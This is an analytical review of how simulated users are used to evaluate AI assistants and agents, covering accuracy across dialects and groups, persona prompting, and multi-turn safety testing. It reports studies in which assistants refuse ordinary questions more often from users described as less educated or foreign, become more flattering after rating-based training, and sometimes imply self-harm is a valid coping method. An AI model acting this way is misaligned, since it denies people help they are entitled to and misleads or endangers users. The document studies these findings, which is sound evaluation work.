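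Some evaluations already include simulated speakers of rarely studied languages. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with different first languages, including Quechua, an Indigenous language of South America, in conversations that end with a health question or a harmful request. The user's first language comes up in the opening message, while education and communication style shape all the messages. This design can show whether a model treats someone differently after learning that they speak Quechua, but not whether it would understand a real Quechua speaker's English. Kondrup and colleagues say they developed the user traits in an "Anglophone and primarily American setting".

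As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare simulated and real users of an AI agent in Hindi, Swahili or Arabic. Chen's sales conversations provide such a comparison in Chinese, but only for one company. No study seems to have given simulated users and non-native speakers of known proficiency the same tasks to complete with an agent. The study by Seshadri and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it didn't include people who struggle with English.

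Such data can be inexpensive to collect. Park and colleagues paid their students roughly $2,800 in total, or about $72 each, for 44 hours of recorded speech. Finding participants may be harder than paying them, as it was for Seshadri and colleagues in Nigeria and among older AAVE speakers.

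## Does telling the model whom to imitate make it more accurate?

Telling a user model whom to imitate changes the results but doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Giving the model a first name and a city brought simulated users closer to Indian participants on one measure but further from Kenyan participants. Models that learn from real users' messages do better, at least on conversations like those they learned from, but researchers have rarely tested them on other users.

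### Fewer polite words, or a name from Mumbai

The simplest fix is to add a line to the prompt. GPT-4o had been about twice as polite as the human participants, so Seshadri and colleagues told it to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice per conversation, and reran their 18 tasks. In a separate experiment, they added a name and a city (Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos), for example "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." ChatGPT supplied 18 typical names for each country. Both experiments used the same human results.

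| Group | Original ECE | Change with less politeness | Change with name and city |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE, all ages | 11.7 | +2.4 | not tested |
| AAVE, all ages | 20.3 | −4.9 | not tested |
| SAE, 18–34 | 13.0 | −5.0 | not tested |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 18.9 | −2.6 | not tested |
| India, 18–34 | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The politeness instruction's effect on SAE speakers differed by age. The error fell by 5.0 points for those under 35 and rose only for those aged 35 or over. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all under 35, so comparing them with SAE speakers of all ages makes it look as if the instruction helped most of the groups that needed it but hurt SAE speakers. Among Americans under 35, the gap in ECE between the two dialects widened from 5.9 to 8.3 points.

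Politeness may not have caused any of this. The researchers re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after each change to the prompt, and chance could explain most of the 11 moves between levels that followed the politeness instruction. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, rerunning the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks, though the real number would probably be somewhat lower. The agent's overall success rate fell from 50.0 to 46.7 percent, a difference of three conversations out of 90.

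The experiment with names shows that the re-sorting can mislead. The agent succeeded with 46.2 percent of the real Indian participants, compared with 50 percent of the simulated customers who had no name or city and 55.6 percent of those who were called Ramesh and came from Mumbai. Adding the name and city therefore raised the error in the average from 3.8 to 9.4 points, even though the ECE fell by 7.9. A shop that wanted to know how often its agent would succeed with Indian customers would have got a more accurate estimate without them.

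Seshadri and colleagues found no obvious stereotypes or cultural references in these conversations, so it is hard to say what the names changed. They don't report repeating the original prompt several times to see how much the ECE varies between runs, a check that would take only 90 conversations per repeat. Without it, the figures for India and Kenya are weak evidence that names help one group or harm the other. The researchers also didn't try a persona prompt for AAVE speakers, the group with the largest error.

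### Instructions about behaviour

Zhou and colleagues tried a longer prompt, which described how to behave but not whom to be. It told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard prompt on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
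| Messages with a polite expression | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that switch approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
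| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Overall index (0–100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The results moved closer to human behavior in the first three rows and further from it in the next four. GPT-5-mini used emotional words at the same rate as people until the prompt asked it to show frustration, and then its rate halved.

Nearly all of the fall in the index comes from two of its parts, the calibration error and the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. The drop in the reactions score is weak evidence because the behaviours are so rare. If the simulated users wrote about eight messages per conversation, the halving of emotional words amounts to roughly five messages becoming three. The worse calibration is more of a concern, though it also comes from a single small experiment. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that fixing some behaviours can disturb others, not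 that prompting can't work.

A prompt that works for one user model may also fail for another. Chen reports that in RealUserSim, a 2026 benchmark of simulated chatbot users, signs of play-acting ranged from 0 to 19.4 percent across models given identical instructions.

To address the problem of simulated customers who never leave, Chen told Claude, which played the parent in the matchmaking conversations, that it might be uninterested or impatient, give perfunctory answers, avoid the subject or not respond. Chen then repeated the paired probe on 200 conversations. Claude had made parents who never bought seem 0.40 stages too interested, and this fell to 0.10 with the new prompt. But parents who did buy went from seeming 0.09 stages too interested to 0.19 stages too reluctant. The difference between the groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29.

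Chen's conclusion that prompting can't solve the problem seems too harsh. The instruction lowered both groups' interest by about 0.3 stages, which is roughly the average amount by which it had been too high. Weighted by the real shares of buyers and non-buyers, the remaining error is only about 0.02 stages. A developer who wanted to know how customers respond on average would gain a lot from one extra paragraph in the prompt.

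The instruction couldn't tell Claude which parents would leave. A developer who wants to test how an agent handles those parents needs to supply that information, perhaps by deciding beforehand which simulated customers will lose interest. Chen suggests training a simulator on real conversations that ended without a purchase, or having a separate model of the customer's willingness set how cooperative the simulator is.

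### Caricature and flattening

Many researchers represent a group by naming it in the prompt, as in "you are a 40-year-old Black woman". *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that this is likely to go wrong in two ways. The model may misportray the group, giving an outsider's picture instead of its members' own views. It may also flatten the group, making its members seem more alike than they are. The paper reports evidence of both from four models and 3,200 human participants across 16 identities.

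Both errors have plausible causes. Most writers don't announce their race or gender before giving an opinion about a refund, so a text that mentions a group is often written about that group rather than by one of its members. A model that favours likely answers will also tend to give the typical one each time, even if half the group would say something else. Wang and colleagues also worry that identity prompts treat a person's identity as the explanation for whatever they say.

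If simulated AAVE speakers are caricatures, a shop's agent may fail in testing on phrasing that few real customers use, and the test will show a disparity that doesn't exist. If they are flattened so that they write much alike, an agent that handles one of them will handle nearly all of them, and the test will leave out customers who write differently.

The most detailed evidence concerns models that rate texts. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a profile to imitate, such as "Black" or "woman". They compared the whole spread of the models' ratings, not just the average, with 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

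One example shows why the spread of ratings matters. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a profanity-filled Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups gave the same average rating on a five-level scale, but the women disagreed more. The men all chose the second or third level, whereas two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle level and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all", although only two of the four women had chosen that rating.

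This example has so few raters that it only illustrates the problem, but the overall results show the same pattern. Without any profile, the models with assistant training matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. On average, naming the group made these models match Black, Asian and female raters worse, and White and male raters slightly better. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar bias, which naming the group didn't consistently correct.

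Accuracy fell most on offensiveness ratings. Telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings further from those of Black raters, by the equivalent of shifting 30 percent of the ratings one step on the five-level scale. The profiles exaggerated how much Black raters and women differed from the average rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than average, but the profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women scored comments only 0.003 higher than average, but the profile "woman" raised the models' scores by 0.039.

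Profiles brought the models' politeness ratings of emails closer to people's, but mostly because almost any profile raised ratings that had been too low (0.38, compared with 0.58 from people). Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Seshadri and colleagues' politeness instruction may have improved the match in the same way. When a prompt improves the match for one group, evaluators should check whether it would do the same for everyone else.

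In base models, by contrast, naming a group moved ratings towards that group's real ratings for every group tested. This fits the evidence that assistant training makes models worse at simulating users. Larger models matched people better overall but responded no better to profiles. These findings come from simulating people who rate texts, but a simulated customer has to write them. Nobody seems to have measured flattening in conversations with an agent.

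A model can caricature users even without an identity label. When Jeong and colleagues strengthened the "user direction" in a model's activations, the model exaggerated the behaviours in its instructions by 17.9 percentage points on average, compared with real users. Pushing the model towards acting like a user in general could also override the profile of the particular user.

### When the agent changes the user

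A persona prompt leaves most details about the person unspecified. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits describe many people, so two runs of the same prompt can produce customers with contradictory histories that are both valid. The model fills in the missing details from whatever it reads next, including the agent's messages.

This can spoil a comparison between two agents. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of two health coaches, both tested with a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms and the other more generally. To keep the conversation coherent, the user model may become a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second, while the evaluator believes that both coaches talked to the same man.

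Suppose the two coaches are equally good, each satisfying 80 percent of athletes and 50 percent of other people. If 60 percent of the technical coach's simulated users turn out to be athletes, it satisfies 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 percent of its users. If only 20 percent of the other coach's simulated users are athletes, it satisfies 56 percent. The evaluator sees a 12-point lead that comes entirely from the difference in who was simulated.

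In general, let $\ell$ be the traits in the prompt, $x$ the traits left open, $a$ the agent and $Y$ the user's satisfaction. A randomised experiment with people estimates

$$\sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, x, \ell]\; P(x \mid \ell)$$

whereas the simulation gives

$$\sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, x, \ell]\; P(x \mid a, \ell)$$

The only difference is the $a$ in the last term. Real people's traits are fixed before they meet the agent, so the agent can't affect those traits. Lin and colleagues call the shift in simulated users "user drift". Giving both agents the same persona prompt doesn't prevent it.

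To detect drift, they ask the simulated user questions whose answers the agent shouldn't be able to change, such as the user's race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative controls. Each question gets its own copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. The researchers then measure how far the answers differ between the two agents:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left| P(z \mid a_1) - P(z \mid a_2) \right|$$

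Here $z$ runs over the possible answers. If 60 percent of one coach's users and 20 percent of the other's call themselves athletes, the TVD is 0.4.

Lin and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had asked for a book or film recommendation. One agent praised a title and the other criticised it. The researchers also ran an opinion survey in which a leading statement came before the question. At first, the prompts gave only age and sex. The control answers differed between conditions for most of the six models, though the size of the difference varied widely.

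Some of that difference would appear even without drift. With 30 trials per condition, the number used for most models, chance alone gives a TVD of about 0.10 on a yes-or-no question that splits users evenly. With five trials, the number used for Gemini 3 Flash, it gives about 0.25. Evaluators can find the right baseline by running the same agent twice and comparing the results.

The proposed repair is to ask simulated users about more of their traits, pick one answer at random, and add it to the prompt for both agents. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift for several models, while adding religion and questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. Part of the later improvement may not be real, because users with longer descriptions probably vary less in their answers, which lowers the TVD that arises by chance. But the measured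 effect of the intervention also changed at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the added traits mattered.

In a test on underrepresented groups, the model may therefore play "a 25-year-old from Lagos" as a different person for each agent, perhaps a more educated one when the agent writes formally. Asking the simulated customer about first language or schooling would be a sensible control. Researchers could use the answers to check that both agents met the same kind of customer, but not that this customer resembles anyone in Lagos.

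### Learning from real conversations

Developers can give the model messages that people actually wrote instead of descriptions of those people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training on relevant examples worked better than demographic prompts for predicting how individuals rate texts. For simulated users, the messages usually come from a public collection of chatbot logs, most often WildChat.

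The simplest way to tell a model whom to imitate is to add material to the prompt, without changing the model. RealUserSim, which Chen summarises, does this with 7,275 profiles drawn from WildChat users, covering tone, writing style, competence, how the person gives out information, and pacing. *UXBench Pro* uses the person's earlier messages instead, but GPT-5.2 still repeated itself about 18 percentage points more than real users did.

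Training the model itself can bring it much closer to the logs. RealUserSim tests how often simulated and real users match on the five kinds of behaviour in the profiles, using 600 WildChat conversations. A 9-billion-parameter model from *MIMESIS* scored 94.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 80.6. This test covers how WildChat's users write, not what they decide. *MIMESIS* also had a low calibration error on τ-bench, but only in comparison with Americans.

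Training doesn't make simulated users accurate in every respect. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), another comparison on WildChat, a prompt with a scenario and a limit on length matched the number of messages real users write better than training did. Real users wrote 4.3 messages per conversation on average, and models given this prompt wrote 4.5. Models prompted with a persona and a goal wrote 7.9. A model trained on the logs without any description of the user wrote 3.6, and one trained with personas and goals wrote 6.0.

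The simulated users in that study also wrote shorter messages than the real users, who averaged 113 words per message, whereas most earlier comparisons found simulated users too wordy. People who paste whole documents into a chatbot may explain much of the difference. If so, a simulator that learned the average message length from such logs would poorly represent a customer who types "Wrong reservation".

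The risk of moving a simulator to a new setting is clearer with UserLM-8B, which was trained on chatbot logs and imitated them well. On τ-bench, it scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o, which had no such training. It expressed certainty in 10.6 percent of messages, ten times as often as people, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The other three specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a simulator on their own 451 participants, because testing it on the same people would have been circular.

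Many evaluations test simulators on data similar to their training data. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trained on 3,200 conversations from seven datasets, two of them simulated, and tested on 700 more from the same datasets. It kept only English conversations with at least four user messages, which leaves out people who write in other languages and people who give up quickly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* also checked its trained simulator against chatbot logs. The simulator matched real users' punctuation and sentiment better than role-playing models did, but the results for word length, capital letters and grammar were inconclusive.

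These tests show that a simulator has learned how users of those chatbots write, but not whether it would work for Kenyan customers. As of December 2026, no published study seems to report how accurately a trained simulator imitates speakers of AAVE, Indian English or Nigerian English. A direct test would train one simulator with a group's conversations and another without them, then compare how accurately each imitates new people from that group. If the first is much better, the group needs to be in the training data. If the two are equally good, developers could worry less about collecting data from every community.

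### Limiting what the simulator knows

Training on messages doesn't necessarily make a model misunderstand things as a person would. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, studied this with reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", got between 95.6 and 98.5 percent, and their spread of scores was less realistic than that of random guessing.

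Balog and Bakken therefore restricted what the models could read. In one version, the model first picks at most four facts from the text, a limit based on research into how much people can hold in working memory. The program then removes the text, and the model must answer every question from those facts. In the other, the model sees the question first and picks two facts that seem relevant to it.

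Given four facts, Llama 3.3 70B came within 3.7 percentage points of the pupils' average, while with the plain persona prompt it was 27.9 points away. Another group of real pupils differed from that average by 2.6 points. The calibration error, a measure Balog and Bakken adapted from Seshadri and colleagues, fell from 28.5 to 6.9 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved about as much, but the stronger GPT-5.4 remained 12.9 points from the pupils' average.

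But the models still failed on different questions than the children did. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated and real pupils found the same questions hard. The correlation between two groups of real pupils was 0.90. Llama's correlation with real pupils was 0.24 with the plain prompt, 0.30 with four facts and 0.46 with two facts chosen for each question. The prompt with two chosen facts matched the difficulty of individual questions more closely, but its average score was still 23.8 points too high. An evaluator would have to choose between a realistic class average and somewhat more realistic mistakes.

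Simpler methods did worse. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones gave the right average by design, but the mistakes were almost unrelated to which questions were hard. Telling a model to act as a below-average pupil had little effect on one of the two tested. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones, so the method seems to work because the model has less information, not because it remembers what a child would.

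The method needed no training data from the children, only their results to check it against. That makes it attractive for groups with few recorded conversations. But Balog and Bakken tested it only on Norwegian pupils, and only on questions with fixed answers.

A simulated user's knowledge also has to change as the agent explains things. *KnowSim* (2026) keeps an explicit record of what the simulated user knows and updates it after each reply. In a test against 705 conversations between AI assistants and people with different levels of knowledge, it agreed with human judgments about the direction of a difference 73 to 74 percent of the time. Estimating what a particular person knows at the start was still difficult.

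A similar limit might help simulate the customer who thinks "settle the difference" means the shop will pay. The program could hide or garble part of each message before the user model reads it. But someone would first have to measure which phrases real non-native speakers misunderstand, and how often. Otherwise the simulated customers would probably fail about as often as real ones but in the wrong places, as the simulated pupils did.

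## What can simulated users show about how helpful an assistant is?

Simulated users can show which of several assistants people prefer on average, at least when the differences are large. They are poor at predicting which assistant a particular person will prefer. Even a correct ranking can hide that the top assistant serves a minority badly. Some assistants, for example, have given worse answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English.

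### GPT-4o in the place of 530 people

The best evidence comes from an experiment that both real and simulated users completed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. The researchers had used the earlier ratings, which came from 1,500 people, to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The "pooled" version learned from everyone's ratings, and the "personal" version also learned an adjustment for each person. The other two assistants were the original Llama and a "prompted" version, whose instructions described the participant.

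Each participant did four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed a message and chose the best of four answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They then talked with all four assistants for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Chosen after the first answer | Average rating compared with the original |
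|---|---:|---:|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. In the realistic condition, it held its own conversations with the four assistants and ranked them. In an easier condition, it ranked the assistants after reading the participant's actual conversations.

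Simulated users in the realistic condition ranked the four assistants in the same order as real users did, while those in the easier condition swapped the top two. The assistants' estimated popularity with simulated users correlated with their popularity with real users at 0.98 in the realistic condition and 0.99 in the easier one. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because each is based on only four assistants.

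GPT-4o did much worse at predicting what each person thought:

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of assistants in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

(The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement in the paper.)

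The bottom row is too high a standard for the realistic condition, because it compares each participant's ranking with that person's own ratings of the same conversations, whereas GPT-4o had new conversations. A participant who talked to the four assistants again might well pick a different favourite.

It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with a program that ignores the participant and always names the most popular assistant, the personal version. Judging by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, people ranked that version first in about 33 percent of rounds, so the program would be right that often. In the realistic condition, GPT-4o did no better than the program at identifying a person's favourite.

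### How the average survives bad individual judgments

Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which it saw the assistants. In the realistic condition, it ranked the first assistant listed best 44.9 percent of the time and the last one best 7.2 percent of the time. People ranked the assistant in each of the four screen positions best between 23 and 29 percent of the time.

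Position thus made a sixfold difference, while people were only about twice as likely to rank the most popular assistant first as the least popular one. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every round, so the effect averaged out across rankings but still added noise to each one. If they had always listed the assistants in the same order, position could easily have decided the winner.

The simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real users raised abortion, immigration to the UK and events after GPT-4o's training ended. The simulated conversations were much more alike than the real ones, especially when they were about emotional wellbeing. A test with simulated users could therefore show that an assistant helps with stress at work but reveal little about how it responds to the variety of problems real people bring.

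The assistants behaved differently with simulated users than with people. On ten-point scales, another model rated their replies to simulated users 1.25 points more opinionated and 0.85 points more specific. The simulated users were therefore judging somewhat different replies from the ones people got.

Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a common but simple method, and that newer simulators may do better. They compared accuracy across conversation subjects but not across regions or languages. The simulation was slightly more accurate in conversations about values and emotional wellbeing than in those on freely chosen subjects.

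Their sample would limit any comparison between groups. The 530 participants were born in 52 countries, but 63 percent were White and 60 percent were native English speakers. Three were born in India and one in Nigeria. Only 17 described their English as intermediate or basic.

The researchers are releasing the paired data, which makes it possible to compare native and non-native speakers in general. Non-native speakers account for roughly 750 rounds, which should be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in how often GPT-4o finds a person's favourite.

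### Telling good assistants apart

Ranking four assistants is a small test. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants, using 909 conversations in which people got help with a maths problem or with writing a document. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the simulated conversations.

The best simulators used detailed profiles of how each person wrote and behaved. Their agreement with people depended on how the researchers grouped the ratings. These are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

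| What is being ranked | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 combinations of assistant and type of task | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The paper's main result is in the middle row of the table, but a developer choosing an assistant needs the result in the last row. For writing documents, the correlation across the nine assistants was between 0.17 and 0.47 for every simulator tested.

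This may be because people rated most of the writing assistants almost equally, with average ratings for seven of the nine between 8.45 and 8.82. When two people used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than a point in 42 percent of cases. With 51 conversations per assistant, much of the human order was probably due to chance too. The simulations did show that people liked Phi-3 medium much less than the other assistants. In maths tutoring, where people's average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, the simulated order was close to the human one.

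Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. In the writing task, 17 of the assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality, and the other scored 5.57. These scores are enough to rule out the lowest-scoring assistant, but the order of the other 17 means very little.

GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations it then simulated, so they would also be hard to produce for new users. The profiles improved the results in the middle row but not clearly those in the last. In maths tutoring, a simulator without a profile ranked the nine assistants slightly better than one with a profile, at 0.97.

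All the participants were based in the United States, Great Britain or Australia, and the study doesn't compare groups of users. But it found that simulated users often failed to reproduce grammar errors and sentence fragments in the writing task, even when their profile called for them.

Users' ratings also don't directly measure how much an assistant helps them. People gave Phi-3 medium an average rating of 5.7 as a maths tutor, one of the two lowest, yet 79 percent of its users reached the right answer, slightly more than with any other tutor. That figure comes from the 33 conversations left after the researchers removed those in which the tutor gave away the solution at once, so it doesn't show that Phi-3 was a good tutor. But even with a simulator that predicted ratings perfectly, an evaluator could still pick the wrong assistant for someone who wants to solve the problem.

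### A correct ranking that hides a loss

Suppose a shop compares two agents, and 10 percent of its customers write in a way that the simulated users don't reproduce. These are invented success rates:

| Users | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% majority | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| 10% minority | 40% | 70% | −30 |
| All real customers | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Simulated customers | 80% | 70% | +10 |

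The simulation correctly ranks agent A as better overall, and its results for the majority are exactly right. But if the shop switched from B to A, the minority's failure rate would double from 30 to 60 percent.

Comparing the simulation with real customers wouldn't reveal the problem if the shop only looked at the overall ranking. If $m$ is the minority's share, A's overall lead is

$$L = (1 - m)\,L_{\text{majority}} + m\,L_{\text{minority}}$$

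With $m = 0.1$ and a 10-point lead in the majority, A would have to be more than 90 points worse for the minority before B ranked higher overall. A smaller group can affect the ranking even less. In *PRISM-X*, the 17 people with intermediate or basic English make up 3 percent of the sample. If all of them had ranked the assistants in the opposite order, the overall result would have been much the same.

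The shop might still reasonably choose agent A, or first fix whatever goes wrong for the minority, but it can't make that decision if it doesn't know about the loss. Separate results for the minority would show the loss only if they came from real members of the group or from simulated users who trigger the same failures.

### Do assistants answer some people worse?

Assistants seem to treat users differently, which makes the example matter more. The 11-point gap between SAE and AAVE speakers suggests this, and so do tests with descriptions of users.

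Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before multiple-choice questions and changed who the user was. In one comparison, the biographies differed mainly in education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
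|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell sharply for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama was less accurate with any biography than with none, even the educated American's, so prejudice against a group can't be the only cause of its drop. In another test, on common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users whose biographies presented them as non-native speakers.

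Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent of questions asked without a biography. It wouldn't tell a simulated Russian villager which bombs release much of their energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead.

The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people tell a chatbot their life story before asking a question. The models tested are also long out of date. Later studies measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the problem persists in newer models. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that newer Claude models were less accurate for users described as having a basic reading level than for advanced readers. Kondrup and colleagues found that some correct answers from GPT-5 and Gemini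 3 models, including health advice, became wrong after simulated conversations with cues such as the user's first language, but they couldn't separate the effect of the cues from that of a longer conversation. It is unclear how the leading assistants of late 2026 would do.

*Lost in Translation* is more relevant to how people really write, because it varied only the wording of requests. Zhou and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.21 points, compared with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points per point of fluency. A user who is one point lower on several aspects of fluency could therefore lose as much as by switching to a much smaller model. Some of the loss may reflect changed meaning, since people rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original request.

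The models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This is a problem for people who ask for help because they find writing difficult. Grammar in the request had little effect on the quality of the answer, while clear content and correct spelling and punctuation mattered more. Language models imitate learners' grammar better than other features of their writing, so a simulated user that reproduces only the grammar could miss most of the effect that learners' writing has on answer quality.

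#### Saying who you are, and writing like it

Telling a model who the user is can have the opposite effect from writing in that user's dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two small open models complete Wikipedia sentences from their openings. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in imitation AAVE and didn't mention race, refusals fell almost to zero. The answers to these AAVE instructions were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text than the answers to standard English ones, but more negative in tone, particularly about politics and religion.

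This result suggests that dialect may not always lead to worse service. However, every AAVE request opened with the same sentence, which began with "Yo" and which the researchers had refined with a language model's help. A different sentence might have had a different effect.

When GPT-4o simulated users in *PRISM-X*, it often repeated details from its profile almost word for word, which real users seldom did. Its writing scored 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for people's. A simulated user that states its identity in polished standard English can trigger a reaction from the agent that most real members of the group would never see, and it can't trigger failures caused by the way those people write.

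### Training an agent on simulated users

When developers also train or tune an agent on simulated users, the agent can learn to serve the people those users misrepresent less well. In the example above, suppose agent B asks customers to confirm what they meant, which the non-native speakers trying to exchange a kettle needed it to do. Simulated customers state their requests completely at the start, so for them the question only adds a message. If the training rewards short conversations, agent B will learn to stop asking and turn into agent A, while its test score improves at every step. Most real customers may be pleased, but the minority who needed the question will fail more often.

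This wouldn't happen with every improvement. An agent that learns to read order records more accurately will probably serve everyone better. The danger is greatest for habits whose value depends on how users behave, such as asking questions, explaining terms or noticing confusion.

*PRISM-X* shows how strongly training can amplify the traits users reward, although its models learned from real people. The two assistants trained on ratings were more flattering and agreeable than the other two, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and behaved more like a friend, by 0.6 points. People preferred both traits, even after accounting for reply length. GPT-4o's judgments favored flattery about as much as people's did, so training on them would probably increase flattery too.

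With people, an assistant tended to become slightly more flattering after the user did, but it became less flattering with simulated users, who were much more flattering from the start. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore conclude that the assistant curbs its flattery, and miss that the flattery builds up with people.

Better results from agents trained with a simulator are also weak evidence that the simulator is realistic. Li and colleagues list how useful a simulator is for improving agents as one way to evaluate it. This test is sensible only if the improvement is measured with people or on real tasks, rather than with similar simulated users.

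Real ratings from a varied population seem worth having even for an assistant that treats everyone the same. In *PRISM-X*, the pooled version achieved about three quarters of the personal version's gain over the original. But Kirk and colleagues report this gain mainly as an average, so it could hide a loss for a small group, as a simulated result could.

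## What can simulated users show about how safe an assistant is?

Simulated users can expose dangerous behaviour before an assistant reaches the public, but a good score with them is weaker evidence that the assistant will be safe with real people. In one medical experiment, simulated patients identified their illness far more often than real people did with help from the same assistants. Developers who publish safety tests also give little information about whether anyone compared the simulated users with the people they represent.

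### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of how it tested a new model. Many safety tests consist of a single message, but someone in distress may reveal the danger only gradually, so developers also use simulated users to test models in longer conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes how Anthropic tests the model with simulated users. Anthropic's policy experts specify the user's persona, goals and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays the user, and Anthropic grades whether the new model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

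In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model did so 60 percent of the time on its own and 94 percent of the time with the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Its responses to single messages on the same subject were harmless 99.3 percent of the time, even without those instructions. The two tests use different requests and grading, but the long conversations clearly revealed problems that the single messages didn't.

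Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the instructions on claude.ai before launch, which partly solved the problem. These findings were useful even if the simulated users weren't typical, because such replies would be bad for almost anyone in distress.

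The percentages are harder to interpret. A score of 60 percent doesn't mean that 40 percent of real conversations about self-harm go wrong, since experts designed the simulated users to be difficult. The margin of error is 14 points, about what 50 independent conversations would give, so the difference from the previous model's 54 percent could be due to chance, and a breakdown by language or type of user would mean little. The scores are also for a model that Anthropic has since upgraded, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

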